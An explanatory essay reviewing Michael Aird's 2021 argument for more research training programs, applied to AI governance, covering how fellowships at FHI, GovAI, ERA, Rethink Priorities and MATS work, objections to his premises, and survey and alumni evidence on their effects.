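# Michael Aird's case for more research training programs, applied to AI governance

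## What research training programs are and how they began

A research training program, usually a fellowship or internship of six weeks to a few months, lets people with little experience of a field do a research project with advice from someone more experienced. Several organizations run them in AI governance, which is research and practical work on the policies, institutions and company rules that shape how people develop and use AI. In 2021 the researcher Michael Aird argued that effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and do what helps others most, produced too few good researchers. He argued that more and better training programs were among the most promising remedies. His argument covered research on many problems, including AI governance.

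Aird was then at Rethink Priorities, a research organization that worked on animal welfare and the long-term future, among other subjects. He later co-led its AI governance and strategy team. He helped with the organization's first internship program, mentored fellows in other organizations' programs, advised their organizers on strategy, and set up a Slack workspace (a shared set of chat channels) where organizers could trade materials and questions. He had also been a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk. His *Collection of collections of resources relevant to (research) management, mentorship, training, etc.* lists an internal document on what Rethink Priorities' internship could borrow from that fellowship.

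Aird made his case in a series of posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. According to the forum's topic page *Research training programs*, he posted the introduction on 11 May 2021. An account of the problems followed on 14 May, a list of goals for any remedy on 21 May, and a list of 19 possible remedies, with training programs listed second, on 28 May. He added a post on PhDs and other training from outside the movement on 11 September. The series was about what he called EA-aligned research, meaning research chosen by the movement's standard of what helps others most, and the "pipeline" for producing it, the steps that lead from a person's first interest to a lasting research job.

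Aird occasionally used AI governance as an example. He cautioned that his outlook probably leaned toward research outside universities and toward questions about the long-term future. By then he had done about eleven months of full-time research at EA organizations and about six in academia. He wrote only a few lines about training programs, so most of his reasons for them are in the other posts.

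### What the term covers

*Quick notes on what I mean by "research training programs"* (Aird, 2021) defines a research training program as one whose purpose is to let people "test their fit for and build their skills in" research, either in general or in a single field. People test their fit by doing the work for a while to find out whether they are good at it and want to continue. Aird saw a benefit in people learning that research isn't a good fit, since he wanted those who would do better elsewhere to spend less time pursuing research positions.

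Students in a course work through a syllabus, whereas fellows in a research training program have to find something out. Aird listed courses and textbooks as a separate remedy. Forum users have applied this distinction less strictly, and the topic page also includes machine learning bootcamps and an AI governance course with a set curriculum.

A fellowship is harder to distinguish from a job. When Rethink Priorities recruited in spring 2022, it offered a temporary fellowship of three to five months and a permanent research assistant post on the same AI governance team, in the same salary band. The fellow would lead or join research projects, as staff researchers did, while the permanent assistant would mainly support other people's research. The fellow's daily work was that of a researcher, but the fellowship was a training program because it had a fixed end and its stated purpose was to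 test and build fit.

A PhD also trains researchers, and for much longer, but it is a large commitment for someone still finding out whether research suits them. Aird pointed out that doctoral students often have to choose a narrow topic in advance and stick to it for years. Even a mostly finished PhD is worth far less as a credential than a complete one, which makes it hard to leave after a year or two. He acknowledged that employers outside the EA movement recognize PhDs, and that PhDs take up little of senior EA researchers' scarce time.

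Government placements are also called fellowships. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, set up a technology policy fellowship that, starting in 2022, placed people in executive branch offices, congressional offices and think tanks for six or twelve months. Fellows got policy training and mentoring, according to Open Philanthropy, but they worked full time at a host organization and had no research project of their own. The difference from a research training program is less clear at think tanks, because their work is largely research.

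### From application to final talk

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford, ran a summer fellowship in 2020 whose organizers, Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, left an unusually detailed record of how it worked. Applicants first submitted a CV and a research proposal. About 300 people applied, and Hadshar and Lorch interviewed about 50 and accepted 27. They used the proposals only to judge applicants, and fellows could work on something else once the summer started. ERA, a Cambridge program, used a different process in 2025, with essay-style questions followed by two stages of interviews. Admission can also be much more competitive than it was at FHI. In 2021, Rethink Priorities received about 665 applications for 11 places.

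Selection teaches applicants little, but it is a form of vetting, which means judging whether someone is good enough to hire or fund. A later employer can take admission to a highly selective program as a sign of ability, even if the fellows learned nothing over the summer.

Organizers then match each fellow with a mentor. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, staff collect project ideas from colleagues, recruit supervisors and pair them with incoming fellows, according to its job advertisement, *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. FHI found 18 mentors for 24 of its fellows, and the other three had no formal mentor. The mentors, all volunteers, came from FHI, other research institutes, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. ERA, then called CERI, offered its mentors £40 an hour in 2022, according to its *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative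 Summer Research Fellowship*.

Fellows spend most of their time on a research project. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* describes two weeks of exploring the field, after which fellows choose a research proposal with advice from their supervisors. At FHI, topics included the relationship between international standards and AI, the supply of skilled workers in the semiconductor industry, and the links between AI, population and military power. By doing a project, fellows learn to narrow a question to a manageable size. They also find out whether they can tolerate weeks of open-ended work with no clear mark of success, which makes up much of a research job.

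Aird at first thought that fellows would learn more, test their fit better and have more to show an employer if they chose their own question and completed the project alone, but would produce more immediately useful work if they took on part of a mentor's project. He became less sure after talking to someone who worked as a research assistant. A mentor who needs the result will read it closely, and much of a fellow's learning comes from that close reading.

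FHI's mentors mostly met their fellows once a week, for 30 to 60 minutes. Fellows learn research skills mainly through these meetings, especially what researchers call taste, a sense of which questions are worth the effort. The meetings also give mentors several weeks' evidence about a fellow, which is more than an interview can provide. FHI also arranged a weekly conversation with another fellow, small groups to discuss progress, and roughly 80 introductions to individual researchers, mostly at FHI. The introductions add little to research skill, but they give fellows people to ask for advice later and make senior researchers aware of the fellows.

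In the last week, 23 of the 27 fellows gave a ten-minute talk, followed by five minutes of questions, to other fellows, mentors and FHI staff. The talk and any paper from the project are the most visible signals for employers. A mentor's reference is less visible but perhaps more informative, since the mentor has seen how the work was done. Aird described two ways a mentor could help a fellow get a job. Some organizations hire through their networks without advertising, and even when anyone can apply, a mentor can encourage a fellow who otherwise wouldn't. He doubted that either mattered much, because he thought open hiring was more common and good candidates tend to get noticed in other ways.

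Fellows plan their next steps partly during the fellowship. FHI held an optional career workshop in the fifth week, which about eight fellows attended. Some fellows go on to a research post or a grant, some pursue a degree, and others decide against research.

### The early programs

Technical AI safety, the engineering side of making AI systems behave as intended, had training programs early. The forum's topic page lists an internship from 2017 and the first AI Safety Camp from 2018. People interested in AI governance mostly entered through broader programs. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organizations, ran a six-week summer fellowship in 2018. Fellows said this was too short, so the 2019 fellowship lasted eight weeks, but its 11 fellows also said it was too short. For that same summer, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which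 studies risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, advertised paid internships of 8 to 12 weeks. CSER's *Summer Research Internship (deadline passed)* included AI strategy and policy among the topics.

FHI's 2020 program grew out of a fellowship that the Centre for Effective Altruism wanted to stop running. It took place online because of the pandemic and lasted six weeks, from 13 July to 24 August. Hadshar and Lorch thought this was a little short for a research project but long enough for what they considered the main benefits, which were changed career plans, new contacts, and knowledge and skills. By their approximate count, 13 of the 27 fellows, or nearly half, worked on AI governance and three worked on technical AI safety. The rest worked on biosecurity, other policy topics or broad questions about humanity's future. This was the only program for which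 Aird, writing in May 2021, pointed readers to an assessment of results.

By then a second wave of programs had begun, many of them at universities. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) advertised a summer research program in April 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a March 2021 grant from Open Philanthropy to pay the program's fellows. SERI's organizers encouraged people elsewhere to start similar programs. Initiatives with matching names appeared in Cambridge (CERI) and Switzerland (CHERI), and CHERI was still recruiting research fellows in 2023.

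CERI, which later became ERA, began as a program covering several kinds of risk and later narrowed to AI. ERA dates its founding to 2021 and expected to have supported more than 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023. According to CERI's announcement, the 2022 fellowship brought students and junior researchers to Cambridge for ten weeks with all expenses paid. It had streams for AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change, and *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* (Aldred, 2022) introduced another for projects that fitted none of these. AI governance had no stream of its own, so its share of the projects is hard to estimate. In 2023 ERA shortened the fellowship to eight weeks. By 2025 it dealt only with catastrophic risks from AI. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* has a separate group for technical governance, which applies computer science to making and enforcing rules for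 AI.

Rethink Priorities started its own program a few weeks after Aird's posts of May 2021, so the posts could not draw on its results. Between June and September it hosted nine visiting fellows and two interns, divided among animal welfare, surveys and research on the EA movement, longtermism (work on the long-term future) and operations. No group was dedicated to AI governance, though a longtermism fellow may have touched on the subject.

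By contrast, Rethink Priorities' spring 2022 call included a fellowship specifically in AI governance and strategy. Rethink Priorities (2022) then reported that its longtermism department had grown from three people to 19 during the year, and that it had hired partly to build people's skills and connections for later jobs. The AI governance team was part of that department, according to Snodin's *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy*. The 19 include temporary fellows, research assistants, contractors and the department's general longtermism team, which had fellows of its own, so there is no separate count for AI governance. Still, Rethink Priorities very probably had AI governance fellows in 2022, because it advertised the fellowship and enlarged the team that year.

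At GovAI, every fellow worked on AI governance. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes three-month summer and winter fellowships for people early in their careers, some of whom were extending earlier work while others were entirely new to their topic. The 2027 London fellowship will still last about three months, from 7 June to 27 August, according to GovAI's *Open Positions*.

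Aird's team at Rethink Priorities became a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in 2023. IAPS's *Michael Aird* says he co-directed it until November of that year. IAPS also has a fellowship, which is no longer only for beginners. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a senior fellow with more than two decades in national security and technology policy, including a high civilian post in the US Army. A definition based on testing one's fit for research and building research skill does not describe such a fellow well.

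## Aird's argument and the objections to each premise

Aird introduced his series with *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021). He wrote that many people had research skills or could develop them, researchers had identified plenty of open questions, and funders were willing to pay for good answers, but that the people, questions and funding came together less often than they could. He gave most of his explanation in *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (Aird, 2021), a list of ten observations about how the effective altruism movement produced researchers. He never set out a single argument from these observations to training programs, so the version below is reconstructed from several posts, and Aird might have divided or worded it differently.

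1. Many important questions have too few people researching them.
2. Employers and funders would pay for more research if they could find people they trusted to do it well, but they lack the capacity to vet, train and manage newcomers.
3. Many people who would be good researchers never get research jobs. Others keep trying for jobs that don't suit them, and need a cheap way to find that out.
4. Training programs supply mentoring and vetting for little of senior researchers' time, and senior researchers have some time to give.

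Therefore, people should create more training programs, expand the existing ones and improve them.

Even if all four premises are true, some other remedy might do more good for the same effort. Aird tried to compare the remedies by ranking them.

### The ranking of 19 remedies

Aird's *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021) listed 19 remedies in very roughly descending order of importance, tractability (how easily people could make progress) and neglectedness (how little others were doing). Creating, scaling and improving research organizations came first, doing the same for training programs second, and increasing grantmakers' capacity third. Mentoring and feedback ranked tenth, vetting eleventh and educational materials fourteenth. Training programs may have ranked above these because they combine several of them, though Aird didn't say so.

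Aird suggested that research organizations and training programs might be complementary goods, each making the other more valuable. More organizations would mean more permanent jobs for former fellows to apply for, and more programs would give those organizations candidates who are more skilled and motivated and whose work has already been assessed. If he was right, a new program is worth less in a field where few organizations are hiring.

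Increasing the number of aspiring and junior researchers ranked only 17th, despite the enthusiasm for training programs. Aird thought the movement already had many such people. Citing Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he saw greater shortages of people with particular skills and of the capacity to train, vet and make good use of newcomers. More newcomers would give employers more candidates to choose from, but the newcomers would give up other work, and some would turn against the movement after repeated rejections or damage its credibility with careless research.

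Training programs add to the capacity to train and vet people, so Aird could consistently want more programs without prioritizing more applicants. In practice it is hard to add programs without also adding applicants, because an advertised fellowship attracts newcomers. FHI's 2020 program rejected about 270 people, some of whom may never have considered research before they saw the announcement.

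Aird didn't put much weight on his own ranking, writing that it was hard to say what it meant, "let alone how much anyone should trust my quick rankings". He had no systematic data on the remedies, and he called his lack of interviews or surveys a weakness of the series. He also warned that some versions of the remedies might do more harm than good. He suggested getting better evidence by tracing people who had joined a research organization, completed a training program or done a PhD outside the movement, and comparing their later work with a reasonable guess at what they would otherwise have done.

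### Open questions and the capacity to vet

Aird considered the first premise, that important questions lack researchers, so clear that he barely argued for it. He pointed to a directory of open research questions, though he acknowledged that many were presumably low priority or already answered. But even a long list of open questions doesn't show that more beginners could answer them.

Buck Shlegeris raised a related problem in June 2021 in *Re your 19 interventions, here are my quick takes* (Shlegeris, 2021), an item-by-item reply to Aird's list. He was a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the movement's grantmaking funds, and was helping to run a new research organization. He thought people outside the movement rarely did research that was useful to it, partly because few questions were defined and explained well enough to hand over. Aird replied that specialists could take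 on questions in fields such as international relations or climate modeling, especially if someone gave them reading suggestions and a mentor. That makes the premise more plausible, but the preparation would take up the time of the same senior people who are needed as mentors.

The second premise led to a long exchange about whether vetting was the constraint. The forum user AllAmericanBreakfast replied to Aird with three grantmakers' comments on an earlier post. Denise Melchin, whose fund supported movement building, saw more need for mentoring and outreach, since the fund received only about 12 applications per round. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought the bottleneck wasn't exactly vetting, because people often came with vague ideas that needed sharpening. Jan Kulveit of FHI wrote that grantmakers often had to consult experts, who were few and very busy. AllAmericanBreakfast concluded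 that the scarce resource was now good projects and people clearly capable of carrying them out. The user added that something will always be the scarcest resource, so a bottleneck doesn't by itself show that anyone is making a mistake.

Aird answered that only Melchin's comment supported this reading, and only for that fund's area. Zabel had partly agreed that vetting was the problem, and the shortage of experts that Kulveit described was one reason vetting fell short. In June Aird added that several managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund had also described strong vetting constraints. His reading of the three comments seems better. He was also claiming only that more vetting would help, even if something else was scarcer.

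Shlegeris, one of the fund's managers, disagreed with Aird about research grants. He estimated that he could assess one in two hours, with half an hour each for talking to the applicant and the mentor, and an hour of overhead. If each grant lasted four months, he could handle the grants for 40 people in five hours a week. Mentoring them would take far longer. But his estimate assumes that each applicant already has a mentor who judged them worth the time, so much of the vetting happens before the grantmaker's assessment. Shlegeris's figures suggest that the main shortage is of people to train and manage newcomers, which is also part of Aird's premise.

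Shlegeris, who had helped design an interview for Triplebyte, a company that evaluated job candidates, wondered whether he should design one for assessing researchers. Another commenter worried that different interviewers would rate the same person differently, because few people might be good at assessing others. The same doubt applies to mentors' references, even though mentors see several weeks of a fellow's work.

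### Who is missing from research

Aird thought many people well suited to research either didn't apply for jobs and grants or found them very hard to get, often because organizations couldn't vet, train and manage these people. He also thought that people who would do better elsewhere often kept applying, which took up reviewers' time as well as their own. He didn't estimate the size of either group.

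Shlegeris objected that the most promising beginners were scarce. He thought Todd was wrong, and that the movement "totally" had mentors for such people. He had twice met undergraduates at EA Global, the movement's main conference, whom he immediately wanted to hire. He would happily have spent ten hours a week managing three more people like them, but he didn't know many. For those merely in the top quarter of Stanford undergraduates in research ability, he thought mentoring was the scarcer resource. He suggested that many strong students first learn a specific skill, such as programming or reviewing the biology literature, which would make them more useful to a mentor later.

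Aird was agnostic about how much it mattered to find exceptional researchers rather than quite good ones, and thought most of his analysis held either way. That seems right for the general case for programs, but the answer affects how organizers should design them. If a few exceptional people account for most of the value, a program helps mainly by finding them, so organizers should focus on outreach and selection. If quite good researchers matter too, teaching matters more. Shlegeris's evidence was two students he had met at conferences, which is too little to settle the question.

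Shlegeris agreed with Aird about people who don't suit research. He thought it unhealthy for people to spend years trying and failing to enter the field. He preferred that they get funding, try very hard for a while and, if it went badly, stop completely and do something else useful. He was discussing cheap housing for aspiring researchers, but a funded fellowship with a fixed end fits his description well.

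### Mentors and their time

The fourth premise goes slightly further than Aird did. He listed training programs among several partial solutions that took more of senior people's time than seemed ideal. He wrote that many senior people would be happy to help, but his examples were one or two half-hour calls, or comments on a shared list of research topics. FHI's weekly meetings took roughly three to six hours per fellow over the program, plus any time mentors spent reading drafts. That is much less time than supervising an employee or a PhD student takes, but more than one or two calls.

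Aird based his optimism on conversations with senior and junior people, and on the willingness of many senior people to mentor for SERI and other programs, as FHI's volunteers had done in 2020. Shlegeris favored more programs but called finding willing mentors "one of the biggest bottlenecks". He thought researchers should be more willing to mentor for an hour or two a week on projects that interested them. He also wanted mentors to aim for results they would use, because otherwise they would be tempted to "snooze on the job".

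MATS is a mostly technical AI safety program that pairs fellows with established researchers. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's forum post *AI strategy career pipeline* (2023), Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that the program had offered support to seven potential mentors in AI governance and strategy for summer 2023. Only Jesse Clifton and Daniel Kokotajlo joined. After reviewing the applicants, Clifton took three fellows and Kokotajlo took none.

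This is good evidence that mentors in AI governance were hard to recruit that summer, at least for a program known for technical work. Kidd didn't say why the other five declined, and less prominent researchers might have accepted. Kokotajlo was willing to mentor but chose none of the applicants, which suggests a different constraint. This fits Shlegeris's view that exceptional beginners are scarce, although the applicants may not have suited Kokotajlo's projects.

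Marcel D, another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, thought organizations worried too much about mentoring. He had done at least four unpaid internships that weren't very relevant to AI governance and gave him little mentoring or other career benefit. He would gladly have taken one on AI governance with almost no mentoring, and he thought feedback from peers could partly make up for that. He had an idea for a pilot that, if it worked, could grow to more than 15 interns and entry-level researchers, with less than one full-time experienced researcher overseeing them.

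Shlegeris thought that doing research projects without mentors was much worse than doing them with mentors, and Aird had observed that people working alone often chose poor questions and lost motivation. But Marcel D was comparing a lightly supervised internship with what he had been able to get, which is the right comparison for someone whom every mentored program has rejected. His pilot might not have reduced supervision time by much. One full-time researcher shared among 15 people could give each of them more than two hours a week, which is more than FHI's mentors spent in meetings. Recruitment would be easier, since organizers would need one supervisor instead of a dozen volunteers. However, a supervisor with 15 interns would know each of them less well and could tell an employer less about them.

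Commenting on Aird's list of remedies, Linch Zhang proposed that the movement could address the shortage by interesting people who were already senior researchers, instead of training beginners until they became senior. Zhang's possible examples included the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the economist Michael Kremer and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Aird agreed that he had given this too little emphasis and suggested another example, Allan Dafoe, who had played a key role in GovAI as an established political scientist.

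The commenter HowieL doubted that Dafoe was an example, and quoted an interview in which Dafoe described a long interest in AI. Dafoe had planned to work on it after getting tenure, but decided not to wait when the program AlphaGo showed in 2016 how far AI had come at the board game Go. He then contacted Nick Bostrom at FHI. Zhang thought the key question was whether Dafoe would have entered the field even if far less writing like Bostrom's had been available. Aird replied that prompting such a move five years earlier would still be useful.

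Zhang's proposal would increase the number of mentors as well as the amount of research, because established researchers can start mentoring much sooner than beginners. Shlegeris was pessimistic because he couldn't think offhand of a case where people outside the movement had done research that was very useful to it. Zhang's idea has more support in AI governance. After talking with numerous experts about hiring needs, Open Philanthropy published 12 examples of people it hoped to bring into the field through its career transition grants. Most were experienced specialists, such as a chip engineer, a technology lawyer and a policy professional with years in Washington. Open Philanthropy said the list was incomplete, so it may still have wanted beginners too.

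### How well the argument fits AI governance

AI governance has important unanswered questions. In the discussion of his observations, Aird quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who wrote that the funder often couldn't tell whether a policy goal, such as tighter regulation of AI, would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them. Open Philanthropy therefore funded research into which goals were worth pursuing. But beginners may struggle with questions this broad. Richard Ngo, one of the seven people MATS had approached, commented in 2023 that very abstract strategic questions were especially hard for junior people, and recommended narrower ones.

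Employers also wanted more researchers. For *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people who were hiring at research organizations, think tanks and AI companies. All were interested in people who could develop policy, which means working out concrete proposals for what governments or companies should do. Demand was high because chances to influence policy had become more frequent. Supply was limited, partly because the work requires both judging whether a policy would do good overall and planning in detail how an institution would carry it out.

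Clarke's interviews support the premise that employers want researchers but can't easily absorb newcomers. GovAI was looking for people who could work with a high degree of autonomy, and Rethink Priorities, whose growth had been limited by the lack of a research manager, had only recently hired one. Interviewees said junior researchers often knew too little about how governments make policy, and that some wrote poorly or had trouble breaking down complex questions. A fellow can work on those last two skills during a three-month project, but learning how a government works takes longer. Clarke cautioned that an organization's interest in a type of person didn't mean it would soon have a job for one.

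Ben Garfinkel of GovAI gave the best evidence that programs were rejecting promising people. In May 2023, also in reply to Stein-Perlman, he estimated that GovAI's summer fellowship accepted about 5% of applicants. He said GovAI was rejecting people who seemed "really promising", and he expected "an enormous unmet need" to remain even if it expanded. A low acceptance rate proves little on its own, since one person can apply to many programs and some applicants are unsuitable. His statement about rejected applicants is stronger evidence, because GovAI had read their applications. He also welcomed new programs, even though they would compete with GovAI for applicants and mentors. That year several organizations had no summer program, and Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities was more excited about creating permanent jobs than fellowships.

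More recent accounts emphasize experience more. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported an 80,000 Hours survey of people running organizations that work on making advanced AI go well. Respondents found it hard to hire people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. One to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty, and several respondents said a short course or fellowship could teach people with relevant skills enough about AI, except for technical research. So a lawyer or civil servant might need only a fellowship to enter the field, while a new graduate might also need a few years in a policy job.

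Supervision was still scarce in late 2025, when MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical AI safety. Even organizations with money had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only those who needed little help. Interviewees trusted a reference from someone who had worked with the candidate more than credentials, interviews or publications. This supports Aird's claim that programs are useful for vetting, though MATS runs such a program and has an interest in the finding. Interviewees also said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, also learned from conversations with more than ten hiring managers, some in policy, that the main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently.

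MATS Research's interviewees thought candidates for governance work mainly lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know what different agencies did or how officials make policy, much of which people learn only by working in government. The interviewees therefore considered placements in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. The report drew on fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, but Barnes's survey had similar findings. Both suggest that the standard fellowship project, a paper written over a summer, prepares people for only part of what employers want.

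The organizations in those interviews also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years because of AI, and judgment and people skills to become more important. If the same happens in governance research, a program that mainly trains people to summarize literature and draft reports will lose value quickly.

Some organizations may need other kinds of staff more than researchers. Topaz et al. (2026) argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* that research programs, including those in policy, now train thousands of people a year, and that the field is more limited by a lack of program managers, operations staff and organizational leaders. This is compatible with Aird's ranking, which put research organizations first, because those organizations need such people to grow.

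There is little recent public evidence about what governance employers want. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of writing on the subject and found that Clarke's 2023 interviews were still the most comprehensive public account for governance. Newer unpublished data suggested demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Zurek, who had been in the field for four months, counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work, and guessed that several hundred people complete them each year.

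Most of these fellowships received plenty of applications, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements. But in 2023, GovAI was rejecting promising people because it had no room for them. Both can be true if the strongest applicants apply mainly to a few well-known programs, or if selectors at the others overlook good people, as Zurek suspected. If qualified applicants are scarce, another program for beginners would mostly compete for the same people, and organizers could do more by recruiting experienced professionals.

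## What fellows gained and how much of it the programs caused

Fellows may finish a program satisfied, more skilled and better connected, and then go on to work in the field. The program deserves credit only for its counterfactual effect, meaning what wouldn't have happened without it. Organizers usually asked fellows about satisfaction, skill and contacts at the end of each summer, and later counts of alumni covered their careers. There is little evidence of the counterfactual effect besides fellows' own guesses.

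### The 2020 fellowship at FHI

Hadshar and Lorch surveyed fellows and mentors when FHI's six-week program ended. They asked the 27 fellows how the fellowship compared with what they would otherwise have done, and the average answer was 8.58 out of 10. One fellow answered 5, meaning about as good as the alternative, and everyone else rated it higher. These ratings mostly measure satisfaction, because fellows had to imagine how their summer would have gone without the program. The pandemic also meant that many of them gave up less to attend than they would have in a normal year.

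Fellows also rated each part of the program on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable). Mentoring scored highest at 1.73, followed by introductions to researchers at 1.67. A series of talks for the fellows scored 1.08, and their final presentations scored 1.00. Eight fellows would have liked a mentor who knew more about their subject, but nearly all of them still rated their mentor highly. If that holds elsewhere, organizers in AI governance can also recruit mentors from outside the field's few specialists.

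The clearest gain was in contacts. Before the program, the median fellow knew five people who had spent more time on questions about the long-term future and whom they would feel comfortable asking for advice. The program added six more. It probably caused most of this gain, since most fellows probably wouldn't have met these people in those six weeks without it. This doesn't establish whether the contacts later helped anyone's career.

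The evidence on skill is weaker because nobody tested the fellows' skills. Hadshar and Lorch judged from the surveys and their own impressions that eight fellows had gained significant research skills. Most of the eight had little earlier experience.

Few careers had visibly changed by the end of the summer. One fellow got a paid research job with their mentor, another got two grants to continue their project and do related research, and a third became an affiliate of a research organization. Four leaned toward further study. Two turned against research careers, which Aird would count as a benefit if they had judged themselves correctly. Mentors also changed their minds about how promising nine of the fellows were, so the program gave them information that the application process hadn't. Hadshar and Lorch didn't break these results down by subject, so the 13 AI governance fellows can't be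 compared with the others.

The program also gave some support to Aird's belief that senior researchers have time to spare. Besides the 18 mentors, Hadshar and Lorch had contacted at least ten people they thought would have mentored a fellow on the right topic, and they hadn't searched widely. Mentors rated the experience 7.2 out of 10 compared with their alternatives, and none rated it below 6. MATS had more trouble recruiting governance mentors in 2023, but FHI drew on its organizers' network, and some of its mentors already worked there.

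Hadshar and Lorch thought the fellowship had clearly done more good than harm but hadn't clearly been an outstanding success. At the same stage, the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2019 fellowship had more obvious successes for its size. Hadshar and Lorch suggested that each of its 11 fellows might have received more attention, that meeting in person might have helped, or that the difference was luck. They also admitted that they hadn't thought about how to draw out criticism, for example through anonymous forms, so they expected their results to look too positive.

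### The surveys of 2021 and 2022

Rethink Priorities ran an exit survey of its 11 fellows and interns in 2021. Participants were positive overall, and several said they had a clearer idea of which skills to build or whether to continue in research. They wanted more help with outside contacts and career choices. Several later received offers from effective altruism organizations, while others continued their degrees. Because the group was small and Rethink Priorities published no ratings, the survey adds little beyond showing that participants generally liked the program.

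A larger survey followed in 2022, when SERI, CHERI and CERI put the same questions to their summer fellows at the start, middle and end of their programs. The programs lasted eight or ten weeks and had 78 fellows in total, working on several kinds of existential risk. 68 fellows answered at least one survey, but only 20 answered all three. The surveys were anonymous, and the analyst could match first and last answers for only 25 people. Findings about change are therefore based on about a third of the fellows, and those who kept answering may have been more satisfied than the rest.

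Fellows enjoyed the programs, giving them 8 or 9 out of 10 on average. At the start, they estimated about an 80% chance that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk, and this estimate hadn't measurably risen by the end. The analyst suggested that it had little room to rise. That is plausible, since people who apply for such a program have often chosen the field already. The high starting estimate also suggests that the programs did little to persuade fellows to enter the field.

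CHERI's fellows began less committed, and their answers changed more. Four of them lowered their estimates significantly, while another raised theirs more than anyone else in the survey. Naomi Nederlof, who founded CHERI, said it had deliberately accepted some people who knew less about existential risk, because a program might make more difference to them. It found most of them through Swiss university newsletters.

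The organizer of a similar fellowship at the University of Chicago reported a very different result from the program's own survey. About two thirds of its fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Those who hadn't known about existential risk came to see work on it as much more important, and many wrote that they now intended to do such work. The organizer gave no figures for these changes, and intentions stated at the end of a summer don't show that fellows went on to careers in the field. Even so, the contrast with SERI and CERI makes sense if programs mainly change the plans of newcomers. Organizers who choose the most committed applicants may therefore get high retention rates but have little effect on who enters the field.

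The results on skill were harder to interpret. Fellows rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project of a year or more, and the average stayed about the same because many ratings rose slightly while a few fell a lot. Yet fellows rated their gain in research skill at 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of similar length.

Perhaps fellows became better at research while learning how hard it is, or started out so confident that there was little room for improvement. Or they may have improved little but wanted to believe otherwise. Some may never have done an academic internship and could only guess at the comparison. Although the programs were meant to teach research, fellows' comfort with research rose less than their comfort with running an entrepreneurial project, such as starting an organization. That suggests some of the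 change was general confidence. Mentors' ratings at the start and end could help settle this, but the survey didn't include any. Even at face value, a rating of 5.7 is only slightly better than an ordinary internship.

Contacts were again among the benefits fellows valued most, along with learning to do research and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs. Fellows who spent at least part of the program together in person would, on average, feel comfortable asking about ten others for a career favor, compared with four for fully remote fellows. They also expected to stay in touch with about five fellows, compared with two. Fellows were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and most of those who attended in person were in different programs from the remote ones, so other differences between the programs may explain part of the gap.

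### Where alumni went

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships. Clay chose programs that might lead directly to a job and counted how many people had done another fellowship before or after.

| Program | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship afterwards |
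|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |

ERA's fellows were about twice as likely as GovAI's to do another fellowship afterwards. Clay counted 13 direct moves between the two programs, in either direction, and suspected that ERA served as an earlier step. He thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of all fellows did another fellowship. A commenter replied that some people may need six months rather than three to change careers.

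Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. This figure is very approximate, because he produced it quickly using AI tools and his own judgment. When a reader asked how he had defined working in AI safety, he replied that he had no formal definition and was "eyeballing it a bit". His data also left out anyone who hadn't listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left a field have less reason to list it. He estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. One reader asked for a breakdown by company and role, which they considered critical to judging whether a program had done good on balance.

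GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that about 60% of the think tank's alumni had settled into a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including other parts of AI safety. This is compatible with Clay's 80%, because a student or temporary researcher working on AI safety might count in his figure but not in GovAI's. GovAI's figure is more useful for AI governance, because it specifies the field, the kind of job and the time since the fellowship.

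MATS, whose fellows mostly do technical research, reported the results of one of its alumni surveys in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Fewer than half of the alumni answered. Of the 72 who did, 78% were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. More than a third of those were working independently rather than for an employer.

A second survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses. In MATS's breakdown by cohort, at least 83% of respondents in every group worked at an AI safety organization, but its written summary gave the share as 50 to 80% or more. Neither figure is reliable, because alumni chose whether to respond and those doing well were probably more likely to. MATS treats the survey as evidence of an upper bound on its impact.

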